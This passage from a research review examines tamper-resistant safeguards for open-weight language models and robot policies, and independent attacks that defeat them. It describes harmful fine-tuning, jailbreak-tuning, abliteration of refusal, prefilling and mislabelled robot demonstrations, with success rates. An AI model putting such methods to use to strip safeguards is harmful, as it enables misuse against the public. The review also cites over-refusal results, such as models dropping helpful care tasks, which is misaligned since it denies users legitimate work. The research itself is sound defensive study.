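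$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ raises the loss on harmful answers, as in RepNoise, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful questions. Lowering the cosine directly would require second derivatives of the loss, which are too expensive to compute for a large model. SEAM instead estimates their effect by moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$ and measuring how the gradient changes:

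$$H v \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Wang and colleagues built the defence in 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. In one test they used seven BeaverTails categories for the defence and attacked with the other seven.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
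|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model kept a general ability score of about 50% throughout. Stronger attacks made the SEAM model useless, as intended, but the weakest attack had some success. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%, and the second row meets that definition. In another test, where the attacker mixed 20% harmful examples into ordinary data, the model kept its general ability and its harmfulness stopped at 9.5%, just under the threshold. Wang and colleagues largely leave to future work attacks designed to teach a model one harmful task while preserving its general ability.

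Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, use a brief simulation. CTRAP takes one step in the harmful direction and trains the released weights so that the model at the end of this step outputs a fixed word, such as "error", in reply to ordinary dialogue:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}});\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}\big)$$

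The first loss trains the model to be safe and helpful. The second, $\ell_{\text{collapse}}$, is low when the model predicts the fixed word regardless of context. After training on 500 harmful examples, the Gemma 2 model with CTRAP gave harmful replies 11.3% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model with standard safety training. However, Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' behalf. Every attack they tested used the same low learning rate, and someone with downloaded weights could choose a different one.

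*SDD* is the simplest of the three. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer harmful questions with well-written but irrelevant text, such as a note about J.K. Rowling in reply to a question about bullying a child. They argue that an attacker who trains the model to stop giving these answers also trains it to write less well. Their derivation assumes that the attack compares the new answer with the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning does not do this explicitly, so the experiments are better evidence than the derivation.

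After training on 100 harmful examples, an ordinary Llama 2 chat model gave answers with the highest harm rating 80% of the time, and the SDD version never did. Harmful training also cut the SDD version's score on a broad knowledge test from 47.0% to 29.3%, near the 25% expected from guessing. Training on ordinary conversations instead raised the score to 49.1%. Zloczower and colleagues later found that both CTRAP and SDD lost resistance under longer attacks.

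SEAM and CTRAP include more specific tests of legitimate fine-tuning, using the same three tasks and the same size of Llama 2 model. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Task | SEAM's unprotected model | SEAM | CTRAP's comparison model | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Sorting news articles | 90.0% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Mathematical word problems | 18.8% | 17.3% | 10.9% | 10.8% |

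The differences are small, although the largest is again in mathematics, and CTRAP lowered a Qwen model's score on the same task by three percentage points. The runs were also short by the standards of robotics. In CTRAP's runs, the model processed 500 examples 20 times each, or 10,000 in total, about a hundredth of the number in each of the first two rounds at Siemens.

In the test most relevant to robots, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the SEAM model on 2,000 questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, paired with safe answers. Its general ability did not fall, and it still refused 98% of truly unsafe questions, compared with 90% for the unprotected model after the same training. So sensitive topics alone did not trigger the loss of ability that SEAM is designed to cause during harmful training, and SEAM also seems to have reduced the accidental loss of refusals.

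### What RepNoise would meet in a robot policy

How these methods would behave in a VLA is a matter of inference, which experiments could show to be wrong.

RepNoise turns the activations for harmful content into noise and preserves those for harmless content, so the two sets have to differ. They differ in text because a recipe for a poison and a refusal to provide one have few words in common. A safe robot task and its unsafe twin share a movement, so their activations may be almost identical in the layers close to the motor commands. The noise term would then degrade the same activations that the stability term preserves, leaving either the hazardous skill intact or the harmless one damaged.

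The backbone gives RepNoise more to separate, since the twins' instructions and images differ. But Karne and Balaji found that robot training weakened the backbone's signal of implied harm, and the action head may respond only weakly to danger that the backbone does represent. A developer could check this before building a defence by running both twins through an ordinary policy and computing the discrepancy $D$ between their activations at each layer. RepNoise has little to separate at layers where $D$ is close to zero.

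A saboteur can also choose the wording of the instructions in the training data. They could record a robot putting a power bank on a stove and label the demonstration "put the power bank on the tray", or use an invented word. Noise tied to hazardous instructions would then have no effect. The camera would still show the stove, but a developer who turned images of stoves into noise would make the policy useless in kitchens. A simple test would be to attack a protected policy twice with the same demonstrations, once with accurate labels and once with false ones.

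Replacing the action head discards any protection stored in it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues found that freezing their model's output layer while building the defence made almost no difference, so the protection must have been elsewhere. This is only slightly reassuring for robot policies, because π0.5's action head is a whole network that can learn a good deal by itself, whereas a language model's output layer is a single matrix. Researchers could test whether protection in the backbone is enough by protecting OpenVLA, installing the untrained head from the OpenVLA-OFT recipe, and training it on hazardous demonstrations.

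A new head is a particular problem for SEAM. The gradient passes through the head before it reaches the backbone, so it depends on the head's weights. SEAM sets the angle between harmful and harmless gradients for the head that the developer released, and the angle may not be the same with another head. An integrator who replaced the head as part of a standard recipe could disable the defence without knowing it was there.

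### When the trap fires on an integrator

The geometry of SEAM's loss also leads to the opposite failure, in which legitimate training triggers the trap. Suppose the developer sets the harmful gradient at 154 degrees to the gradient for general robot skills (a cosine of −0.9). If the gradient for an integrator's task is within 18 degrees of the harmful one (a cosine of at least 0.95), it is at least 136 degrees from the gradient for general skills (a cosine of −0.72 or lower). Each of the integrator's early steps would then damage the rest of the policy almost as much as an attacker's would.

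These angles are only an illustration. A developer could add such tasks to the harmless examples, but if their gradients nearly match the harmful ones, training can't make the two sets oppose each other unless it first finds a difference between them. SEAM's success with dangerous-sounding questions doesn't show that it would work on these tasks, because the model was learning safe answers to those questions, whereas a harmless task and its harmful twin require the same movement.

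A collapse triggered by mistake would look to an integrator like an ordinary failed run. At a learning rate of 0.00008, SEAM's general ability fell only partway, from 50.9% to 37.3%. A robot policy in a similar state might still complete some trials, and its owner would have good reason to suspect the camera position, the normalisation or a lack of demonstrations. The usual remedy is to record more data and train for longer, which would make the collapse worse. Downloading the weights again would undo the damage, but the time spent would be lost, and a second run on the same data would probably fail in the same way.

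A chat model that collapses into repeating "error" is harmless, but a robot policy that loses its general ability sends wrong commands to motors. CTRAP has an advantage here because the developer chooses what the collapsed model outputs, and the obvious choice for a robot is to stand still. But no single output makes every robot stand still. With the usual normalisation, an output of 0 corresponds to the midpoint between $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$. That is often close to a standstill on an arm controlled by joint velocities, but on an arm controlled by absolute joint angles it commands the joint to move to the middle of its usual range, even if something is in the way.

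SDD would be harder still to transfer to robots. A language model can answer any question with a coherent but unrelated paragraph about an author, but a robot told to put a power bank on a stove cannot competently fold a towel if there is no towel on the table. Withdrawing the arm, as in HazardArena's refusal demonstrations, is safer, but it would not give the attacker's training a useful skill to destroy.

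Self-destruction may also deter a robot saboteur less than someone misusing a chat model. Harmful fine-tuning of a chat model is most useful if the model can also answer harmful questions outside the training data, which takes general ability. Chen, Lu and colleagues accept that their protected model can still learn the harmful answers it is trained on, but expect it to fail on new questions. A saboteur who wants a single movement needs less general ability. But the robot must still find the object and correct its own errors, so a severe loss of ability might stop the sabotage anyway.

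Researchers could test both risks on one protected policy. They would fine-tune one copy on hazardous tasks and another on closely matched safe tasks, then measure each copy's success on the tasks it was trained on and on a set of unrelated ones. The defence would be working if the first copy failed at the hazardous tasks while the second learned the safe ones and kept its other skills. If both copies learned the movements they were trained on but lost their unrelated skills, the defence would have harmed the integrator without stopping the saboteur.

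## How the defences fared against adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker chooses the method and budget after seeing the defence. Anyone who downloads a protected model can do this by trying several kinds of training and keeping whichever works. A developer's test usually fixes these choices in advance, with one or two datasets, a few learning rates and a set number of steps, so passing it shows only that the defence withstands those particular attacks.

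Testing against a weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is, as happened with Booster, which limits how much one simulated step of harmful training can help an attacker. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster on the language model Qwen3-8B against an attack that lasted at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. Tuning reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. A full-strength attack then raised the same protected model's harmfulness to at least 0.82.

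Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, had already met this problem. Zloczower and colleagues recount that in 2019 Carlini and colleagues advised testers to plot an attack's success against its number of iterations and check that doubling the number makes no difference. Carlini and colleagues saw few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. When an attacker retrains a model, a training step is the equivalent of an iteration.

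All the measurements that follow come from language models.

### Changing one detail

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined RepNoise, which turns harmful activations into noise, and TAR, which trains against simulated attacks. Zloczower and colleagues report that, in this study, small changes to the attack overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. The changes were to the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template (the standard text placed around a user's request) and the fine-tuning data.

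None of these changes takes special skill, and integrators make most of them without thinking, because each has its own software, schedule and data. Even without an attacker, then, a developer could not predict from one integrator's run how well a defence this sensitive would hold up in another's.

Qi and colleagues concluded that tamper-resistant safeguards are extremely hard to evaluate and that the results can easily make them look more durable than they are. They advised researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threats.

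Sarah Zhang's thesis at MIT examined the variation between runs more closely.

Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked TAR both by training all the weights and by training only a few, which takes less compute. TAR did better than no safeguard, but the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. An attacker can rerun a failed attack, and one that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Tamirisa and colleagues' published results are averages over three seeds, which don't show this variation, whereas an attacker would keep the best of the three.

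### Four ways of anticipating an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the weakness exposed by changing a seed or a schedule goes deeper than careless engineering, because every defence has to represent the future attacker in its training loss, and that representation is always limited. They reduce fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, to four loss templates. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which keeps the model safe and useful.

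**Robust basin.** The model has to stay safe when something disturbs its weights or activations by a bounded amount $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the developer allows for, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. Five defences follow this template, including Vaccine, which disturbs the activations, and VAA, which disturbs the weights and concentrates on the safety examples the model handles worst.

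**Information removal.** RepNoise is the main example. The loss penalises skill at harmful answers, measured by the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$, and any useful structure $R_{\text{purge}}$ left in the activations for harmful data $\mathcal{D}_h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \alpha R_{\text{purge}} - \beta \mathcal{L}_h$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each penalty counts.

**Look-ahead.** The developer simulates an attack and penalises an undesirable result $R$ at the weights $\theta'$ where it ends:

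$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

MLAC, TAR, Booster and CTRAP all do this.

**Coupling trap.** SEAM and SDD add a term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$, that ties progress on harmful data to damage on harmless data, without simulating an attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$$

The robust basin shows this limit most clearly. Suppose the developer has made the model safe against every weight change of length up to $\rho$, and no training step moves the weights by more than $s$. The attacker then needs at least $\rho/s$ steps to leave the protected region. Doubling $\rho$ doubles this minimum, but a learning rate ten times higher cuts it to roughly a tenth. The loss did not constrain the model outside that region. Similarly, a look-ahead defence that simulates 64 steps has no term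 for step 65, and a coupling trap shapes the gradients at the weights the developer trained, but fine-tuning soon moves the model away from those weights.

This is a reason to expect resistance to wear off, but it doesn't determine when. MLAC simulated attacks of only 16 steps and still protected a tiny model against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how far protection extends beyond the simulated attack.

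### The same attack, for longer

Zloczower and colleagues ran those experiments on six defences: Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning from the robust-basin group, Booster and CTRAP from the look-ahead group, and SDD. They applied each defence to four open chat models, then attacked the defended models with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Each attack made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps of eight examples, at one of three learning rates. At 21 points during each attack, they scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and tested its general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

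In all 72 runs on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372, but individual rises ranged from 0.022 (almost no change) to 0.520 (near-total failure). In most runs the rise came during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

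The table gives four other runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Harmful training made the Vaccine model more capable than it was at release, so the attacker gained general ability as well as harmful behaviour. CTRAP is designed to make harmful training ruin the model, but the model lost only about 13% of its general ability. That is slightly more than the 10% loss that Hossain and colleagues allow for a successful attack, but far from a collapse. The Qwen3 model defended with VAA did collapse, scoring near the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

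VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the pattern. The model's harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate, but the defence had lowered its general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. Attackers and legitimate users alike might do better with an older, unprotected model.

Zloczower and colleagues varied little besides the length of the attack, so that nobody could attribute the failures to a tailored method. An attacker who also chose the data and the training objective could do at least as well. However, each run used a single seed, and Qi and colleagues had shown that results can vary considerably between seeds. An individual result, such as the one for VAA on Zephyr, could change on a second attempt, although the choice of seed is unlikely to explain rises in all 72 cases. The study tested six defences, but not RepNoise, TAR or SEAM.

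### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain and colleagues varied the attack much more widely. Their benchmark covers 21 open models and nine attacks. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one changes the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. For each model and fine-tuning attack, the software tested 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit on lost ability. The learning rates spanned a factor of 1,000, and the number of steps ranged from 16 to 1,024.

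For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. The most effective was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests with a particular framing so that it learns to comply when that framing appears. This attack averaged 0.84 across the models, but training all the weights on harmful examples reached 0.82 and plain LoRA reached 0.81, so an attacker gained little from the more elaborate method.

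Larger models were no safer. In a smaller trial with 64 harmful examples, LoRA raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Small models scored lower mainly because their harmful answers were of lower quality. After the attack, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused 12% of requests and the 8B version refused 10%. A low score can therefore reflect failure rather than refusal, and HazardArena's commit rate helps to separate the two for robots.

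Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. Hossain and colleagues used the weights released by the defences' developers. Most of the defences made little or no difference. CRL, which trains the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently, had a worst case of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR did best, lowering the worst case by 0.12.

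They also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of them, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune, left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general ability from about 0.4 to below 0.1, yet harmfulness after attack still averaged at least 0.70. The rebuilt TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

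Rebuilding a defence can put it at a disadvantage. CTRL's damage to general ability, for example, seems to come from the training data or settings, because ordinary training on the same data did at least as much harm. The rebuilt versions used the settings from the original papers, which may not suit a newer model. With settings tuned for each model, Booster and a variant of TAR did better against the weak attack and mostly did less harm to capability, but they still failed against the strong attack.

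### What TAR's resistance cost

TAR's lower worst case came with a serious loss of general ability. Before any attack, the released TAR model scored about 0.18 on the benchmark's test of knowledge and reasoning, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this loss was a failure to follow instructions, as 22% of its responses did not include the answer letter that the test required. When Hossain and colleagues used another model to grade the answers by their content, the score rose only to 0.24.

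Another independent test found the same collapse. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that testing a model only before and after an attack misses what happens in between, since a safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails at step 50. They therefore test the model every 100 steps over a 500-step attack and combine the results in one number:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\, C(t)\, dt$$

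$S(t)$ is the model's safety at step $t$, defined as its error rate on biosecurity questions, and $C(t)$ is its accuracy on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied, safety raises the score only while the model remains capable.

TAR ranked last of eleven models. Over the attack, it scored 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. (The paper gives its combined score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another, but it ranks last either way.) The safety score is an error rate, so the model answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, while guessing among four options would get about 25%. The model must often have given no usable answer, much as Hossain and colleagues observed, so its high safety score is weak evidence that TAR had removed the knowledge.

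A model trained with LAT, which disturbs internal activations during safety training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for the undefended baseline. Dahlgren and Muhamed count this as an improvement, but they used only 100 questions per test, so a difference of 0.005 could easily be noise. The two models also had different bases, as the LAT model was built on Llama 3 and the baseline was Llama 3.1.

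TAR's resistance is still real. After malicious attacks, the released TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Using a different automatic judge, Hossain and colleagues measured an average harmfulness of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. But the attacker's 10% allowance applies to a score that was already low, so even a successful attack on TAR produces a poor model. A robot policy that lost this much performance before fine-tuning would fail the stability condition, however well it resisted attacks.

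### When the data are harmless

The two attacks that use harmless text are closer to what an integrator does. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,350 passages from books, and harmfulness still rose, with little loss of general ability. Averaged over the two attacks, harmfulness was 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 with CRL, which had made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

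These figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical accident, because the software searched for the settings that did the most damage. An integrator searches for settings that make the robot work and would choose the most damaging ones only by chance, but an integrator who never tests for refusals would have no way of noticing the damage.

CRL's result suggests that a method can reduce accidental loss of safety without stopping an attacker, but this can't be assumed of every method. RSN-Tune retrains a small set of neurons that respond to harmful requests, specifically to protect safety during harmless fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that their version of it helped, and they got the same null result with the developers' own code.

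### Attacks that need no training

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM are all designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress an activation pattern associated with refusal. Prefilling leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, which the model then continues.

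They built SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used questions from BeaverTails. The table gives the share that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The result for SEAM follows from its design, because only harmful training steps set off its trap and abliteration involves no such steps. One abliteration edit chosen in advance lowered the SEAM model's score on a broad knowledge test only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

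Kuo and colleagues obtained the abliteration figures by trying 96 versions of the edit and counting a question as a success if any version drew a harmful answer, which favours the attacker. When they used a single version, selected on separate questions, the rate of harmful answers was 58% for SEAM but 6% for TAR, barely above TAR's rate with no attack.

However, it is still unclear how well TAR resists abliteration. In a second experiment on BeaverTails, Kuo and colleagues used a different automatic judge, and abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 99% against the undefended model. TAR's advantage shrank from 59 percentage points to 16. On a small Gemma model, with the original judge, abliteration succeeded 76% of the time against TAR. The second experiment also included a fine-tuning attack that used 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, repeated 20 times.

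| Model | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

RepNoise and SEAM hardly slowed this fine-tuning attack. SEAM's developers had reported harmfulness of only 9.5% after training on data that was 20% harmful. The two results are not directly comparable, because Kuo and colleagues trained their SEAM model on a different dataset and scored it with a different judge. They also built their version of TAR with only 4 to 16 simulated attack steps instead of the original 64, so the original version might have done better.

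ART, in the last row, is the paper's own defence. It extends the look-ahead idea to abliteration by simulating the edit during training and penalising the edited model for harmful answers. By itself, it reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did not protect against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both attacks, though they still often succeeded. ART alone also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

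It is unclear how either attack would carry over to robots. Abliteration depends on refusal having a distinct internal signature, and nobody seems to have checked whether a policy that refuses by withdrawing its arm has one. Prefilling has a closer physical counterpart in starting the robot partway through a task. Several policies that had unlearned a prohibited task still completed it when started this way, so robot developers should test for this even if the weights are hard to retrain.

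### Several hundred steps

In a review first circulated in 2025, Casper and colleagues reported that adversarial fine-tuning undid ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Methods that lasted longer tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

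The later tests give little reason to raise that number. In most of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the model became more harmful within the first 1,125 steps, and Hossain and colleagues never needed more than 1,024. Abliteration needs no training steps, so counting them can't fully measure the effort an attack takes. The number also depends on which attacks researchers have tried. Casper and colleagues list several that had not yet been used against tamper-resistant methods, such as pruning a model's weights or merging it with another model.

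Supporters of these defences can reply that a delay is worth having. Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps, which is consistent with the independent estimate, and they present their results as evidence that progress is possible, not as a solution. Casper and colleagues likewise think such methods can at most make harmful fine-tuning onerous. An attacker with little skill may give up when the first trial fails rather than run 40. TAR reduced the success of fine-tuning by about a third in the experiment by Kuo and colleagues, and Booster worked well on one model when harmful data were scarce and training was short.

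The problem with this reply is that one person can do the fine-tuning and share the result with everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A robot policy fine-tuned to stop refusing would be just as easy to copy. A hazardous skill taught on one robot arm would spread less easily, because someone with a different arm would usually have to retrain the policy first.

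## Whether harmful and legitimate robot retraining can be told apart

Developers of language-model defences could at least describe the training they wanted to block, such as conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. A robot developer has to stop a saboteur's training run and let an integrator's through, and there are four reasons to doubt that changes to the weights can do this:

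- The same motion can be harmless or harmful depending on its setting, so the two runs may use nearly the same data.
- An ordinary robot run is much longer than the attacks these defences have withstood.
- Fitting a policy to a new body changes the parts of the model where a barrier would have to sit.
- Building a barrier takes examples of harm, which are scarce and dangerous to record.

Better engineering might overcome most of these obstacles. It could not overcome a complete overlap in the data, but only some harms involve one.

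### When the training data look the same

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need layered, context-aware safety measures. Chen and colleagues cite this argument in HazardArena, their benchmark of safe/unsafe twins. One of the paper's co-authors, Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, flow rate and trajectory are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He contrasts this with a chatbot, which should not give out a bomb recipe no matter who asks. The contrast is a little too sharp, since chat models also get harmless questions that sound dangerous, and RepNoise made one model worse at answering them. But whether an action is harmful depends on context far more often for robots than for chatbots.

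According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the paper proposes three kinds of protection: explicit rules in the model's instructions, checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes safety information. Only the training data would change the model's weights. The paper is about robots that people trick or instruct badly, so it does not address retraining directly. Its point about context still applies, because a barrier against a harmful movement cannot work if the movement is ordinary.

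A saboteur might not need any hazardous demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues trained π0 only on harmless tasks, the model also got better at the hazardous counterparts of those tasks.

Karne and Balaji's kitchen test is the extreme case, because only the stated purpose made a task harmful. Someone training a robot for such a task can leave the purpose out of the instructions, which leaves a dataset that an honest integrator might have recorded. Karne and Balaji note that the camera may not show the relevant context either, such as who will be affected.

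No property of the released weights can distinguish two training runs on identical data. A standard bound shows how far this extends to data that are only similar. Suppose a harmful run and a harmless run start from the same weights and use plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between their gradients at any given weights, and let $K$ limit how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. After $T$ steps, the two sets of weights satisfy

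$$\lVert \theta_T^{\text{harm}} - \theta_T^{\text{safe}} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{K}\Big[(1+\eta K)^T - 1\Big]$$

If $\delta$ is zero, both runs end at the same weights. Otherwise the bound loosens quickly as training continues. With $\eta K = 0.001$, the bracket is about 0.65 after 500 steps and about 480 million after 20,000. The bound therefore rules out very little for long runs, and a defence could in principle turn a small difference in data into a large difference in outcome. But a policy that sensitive might also react to harmless differences, such as a camera moved by a few centimetres, and two integrators with similar data could end up with very different robots.

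Many care tasks closely resemble harmful ones. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, asked three general vision-language models to plan forces for a robot arm. The helpful tasks were setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck and making a surgical incision. The harmful ones were breaking a wrist, strangling a neck and stabbing a man. Adding Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human to the prompt cut harmful plans from 53% to 19%, but also cut helpful plans from 50% to 38%. In a second test, which asked for a gripping force, harmful responses fell from 67% to 1.7% and helpful ones from 91% to 45%.

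The models behind these averages differed widely. In the gripping test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving helpful responses altogether, while GPT-4.1 Mini kept all of them. In the first test, GPT-4.1 Mini's harmful plans fell from 84% to 27%, while its helpful plans fell only from 75% to 72%. Harmful responses can therefore be reduced while keeping most of the helpful ones, at least when the request specifies whether the robot should massage or strangle. The study changed only the prompts, not the models' weights. It classified responses by the amount of force and did not check whether the movements would have worked.

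Some harms may be easier to recognise in training data. Few factory or household datasets are likely to contain weapons, so a developer could direct the defence at weapon handling. Earlier results offer some support for this. Refusal-trained π0 seldom failed on obvious hazards such as a power socket, and TAR protected restricted technical knowledge much better than it protected refusals.

The movement would still be common, since a robot also squeezes a trigger to use a spray bottle or a cordless drill. The defence would have to depend on what the object looks like. It also wouldn't cover stoves, sockets and knives, which account for many of the hazards in HazardArena.

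### How long an ordinary run lasts

Integrators train robot policies for much longer than most researchers have fine-tuned protected language models when attacking them. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a typical recipe for fine-tuning VLAs for the SO-100, a low-cost arm: 20,000 steps with 128 sequences per step. The table compares this and other robot runs with the 500 steps in TAR's default test.

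| Training run | Steps | Multiple of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, TAR's default test | 500 | 1 |
| Harmful text, longest setting tried by Hossain and colleagues | 1,024 | 2 |
| Harmful text, Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 7 |
| Robot arm organising test tubes, Seeed Studio | 10,000 | 20 |
| π0 on harmless twin tasks, Chen and colleagues | 20,000 | 40 |
| SO-100 arm, *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* | 20,000 | 40 |
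| π0.5 at Siemens, first two rounds | 30,000 | 60 |

If a barrier wears off after 500 steps of any kind of training, it lasts only the first 2.5% of an integrator's 20,000-step run. The integrator then deploys an unprotected policy and may publish it. If the barrier holds for all 20,000 steps, it may prevent the integrator from getting the robot to work.

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four defences, including CLAMP, which its developers designed to hold for thousands of training steps. They used image generators and image classifiers, and also tried CLAMP on three language models. They varied the attack one part at a time, by using newly collected examples of the same harmful content, raising the learning rate (for example, from 0.0001 to 0.001), or rewriting the attention weights without changing the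 model's outputs. Such changes substantially weakened the protection, and in some cases the protected model relearned the blocked ability at least as quickly as an unprotected one.

These defences seem to resist particular training methods more than harmful purposes. Integrators use different data and learning rates, so the defences could hinder an integrator whose settings resemble the simulated attack and fail to stop a saboteur whose settings differ from it.

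However, the number of steps is a poor measure of how far training moves a model, because batch sizes and learning rates differ. Counting examples instead makes the comparison worse for the defender. The SO-100 recipe processes 2.56 million sequences, about 95 times as many examples as the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues. Its learning rate is 0.00001 for pretrained weights and 0.0001 for new parts such as an action head, so each step may move the backbone only slightly. That doesn't help the defender much, because a saboteur can use the same low rate, and SEAM already failed its developers' own test at 0.00002.

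Direction matters more than either. Suppose a 500-step attack moves the weights straight along one harmful direction, and an integrator's steps are of the same length. The integrator's 20,000 steps travel as far in that direction if their average overlap with it, measured as a cosine, is

$$\frac{500}{20{,}000} = 0.025$$

That is an angle of 88.6 degrees, almost a right angle. If the integrator's steps are a tenth as long, the threshold rises to 0.25, an angle of 75.5 degrees. But if the overlap changes sign at random, the movements mostly cancel out. Even 20,000 steps taken entirely along the harmful direction, forwards or backwards at random, would typically end only about 141 step lengths from the start. An integrator's run can be very long and still leave the barrier intact if it has no consistent drift towards harm.

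Evidence is mixed on whether harmless training drifts towards harm. Gulati and Raval found that harmful fine-tuning of a vision-language model acted through very few dimensions, regardless of the size of the LoRA matrices, which would leave many other directions for harmless training. But *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral models on mathematics problems, film reviews or computer code made attacks on them more successful. These datasets had no explicit harmful content, so harmless training evidently can drift towards harm. It is unknown whether robot demonstrations cause the same drift in a policy's refusals.

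### Layers that adaptation leaves alone

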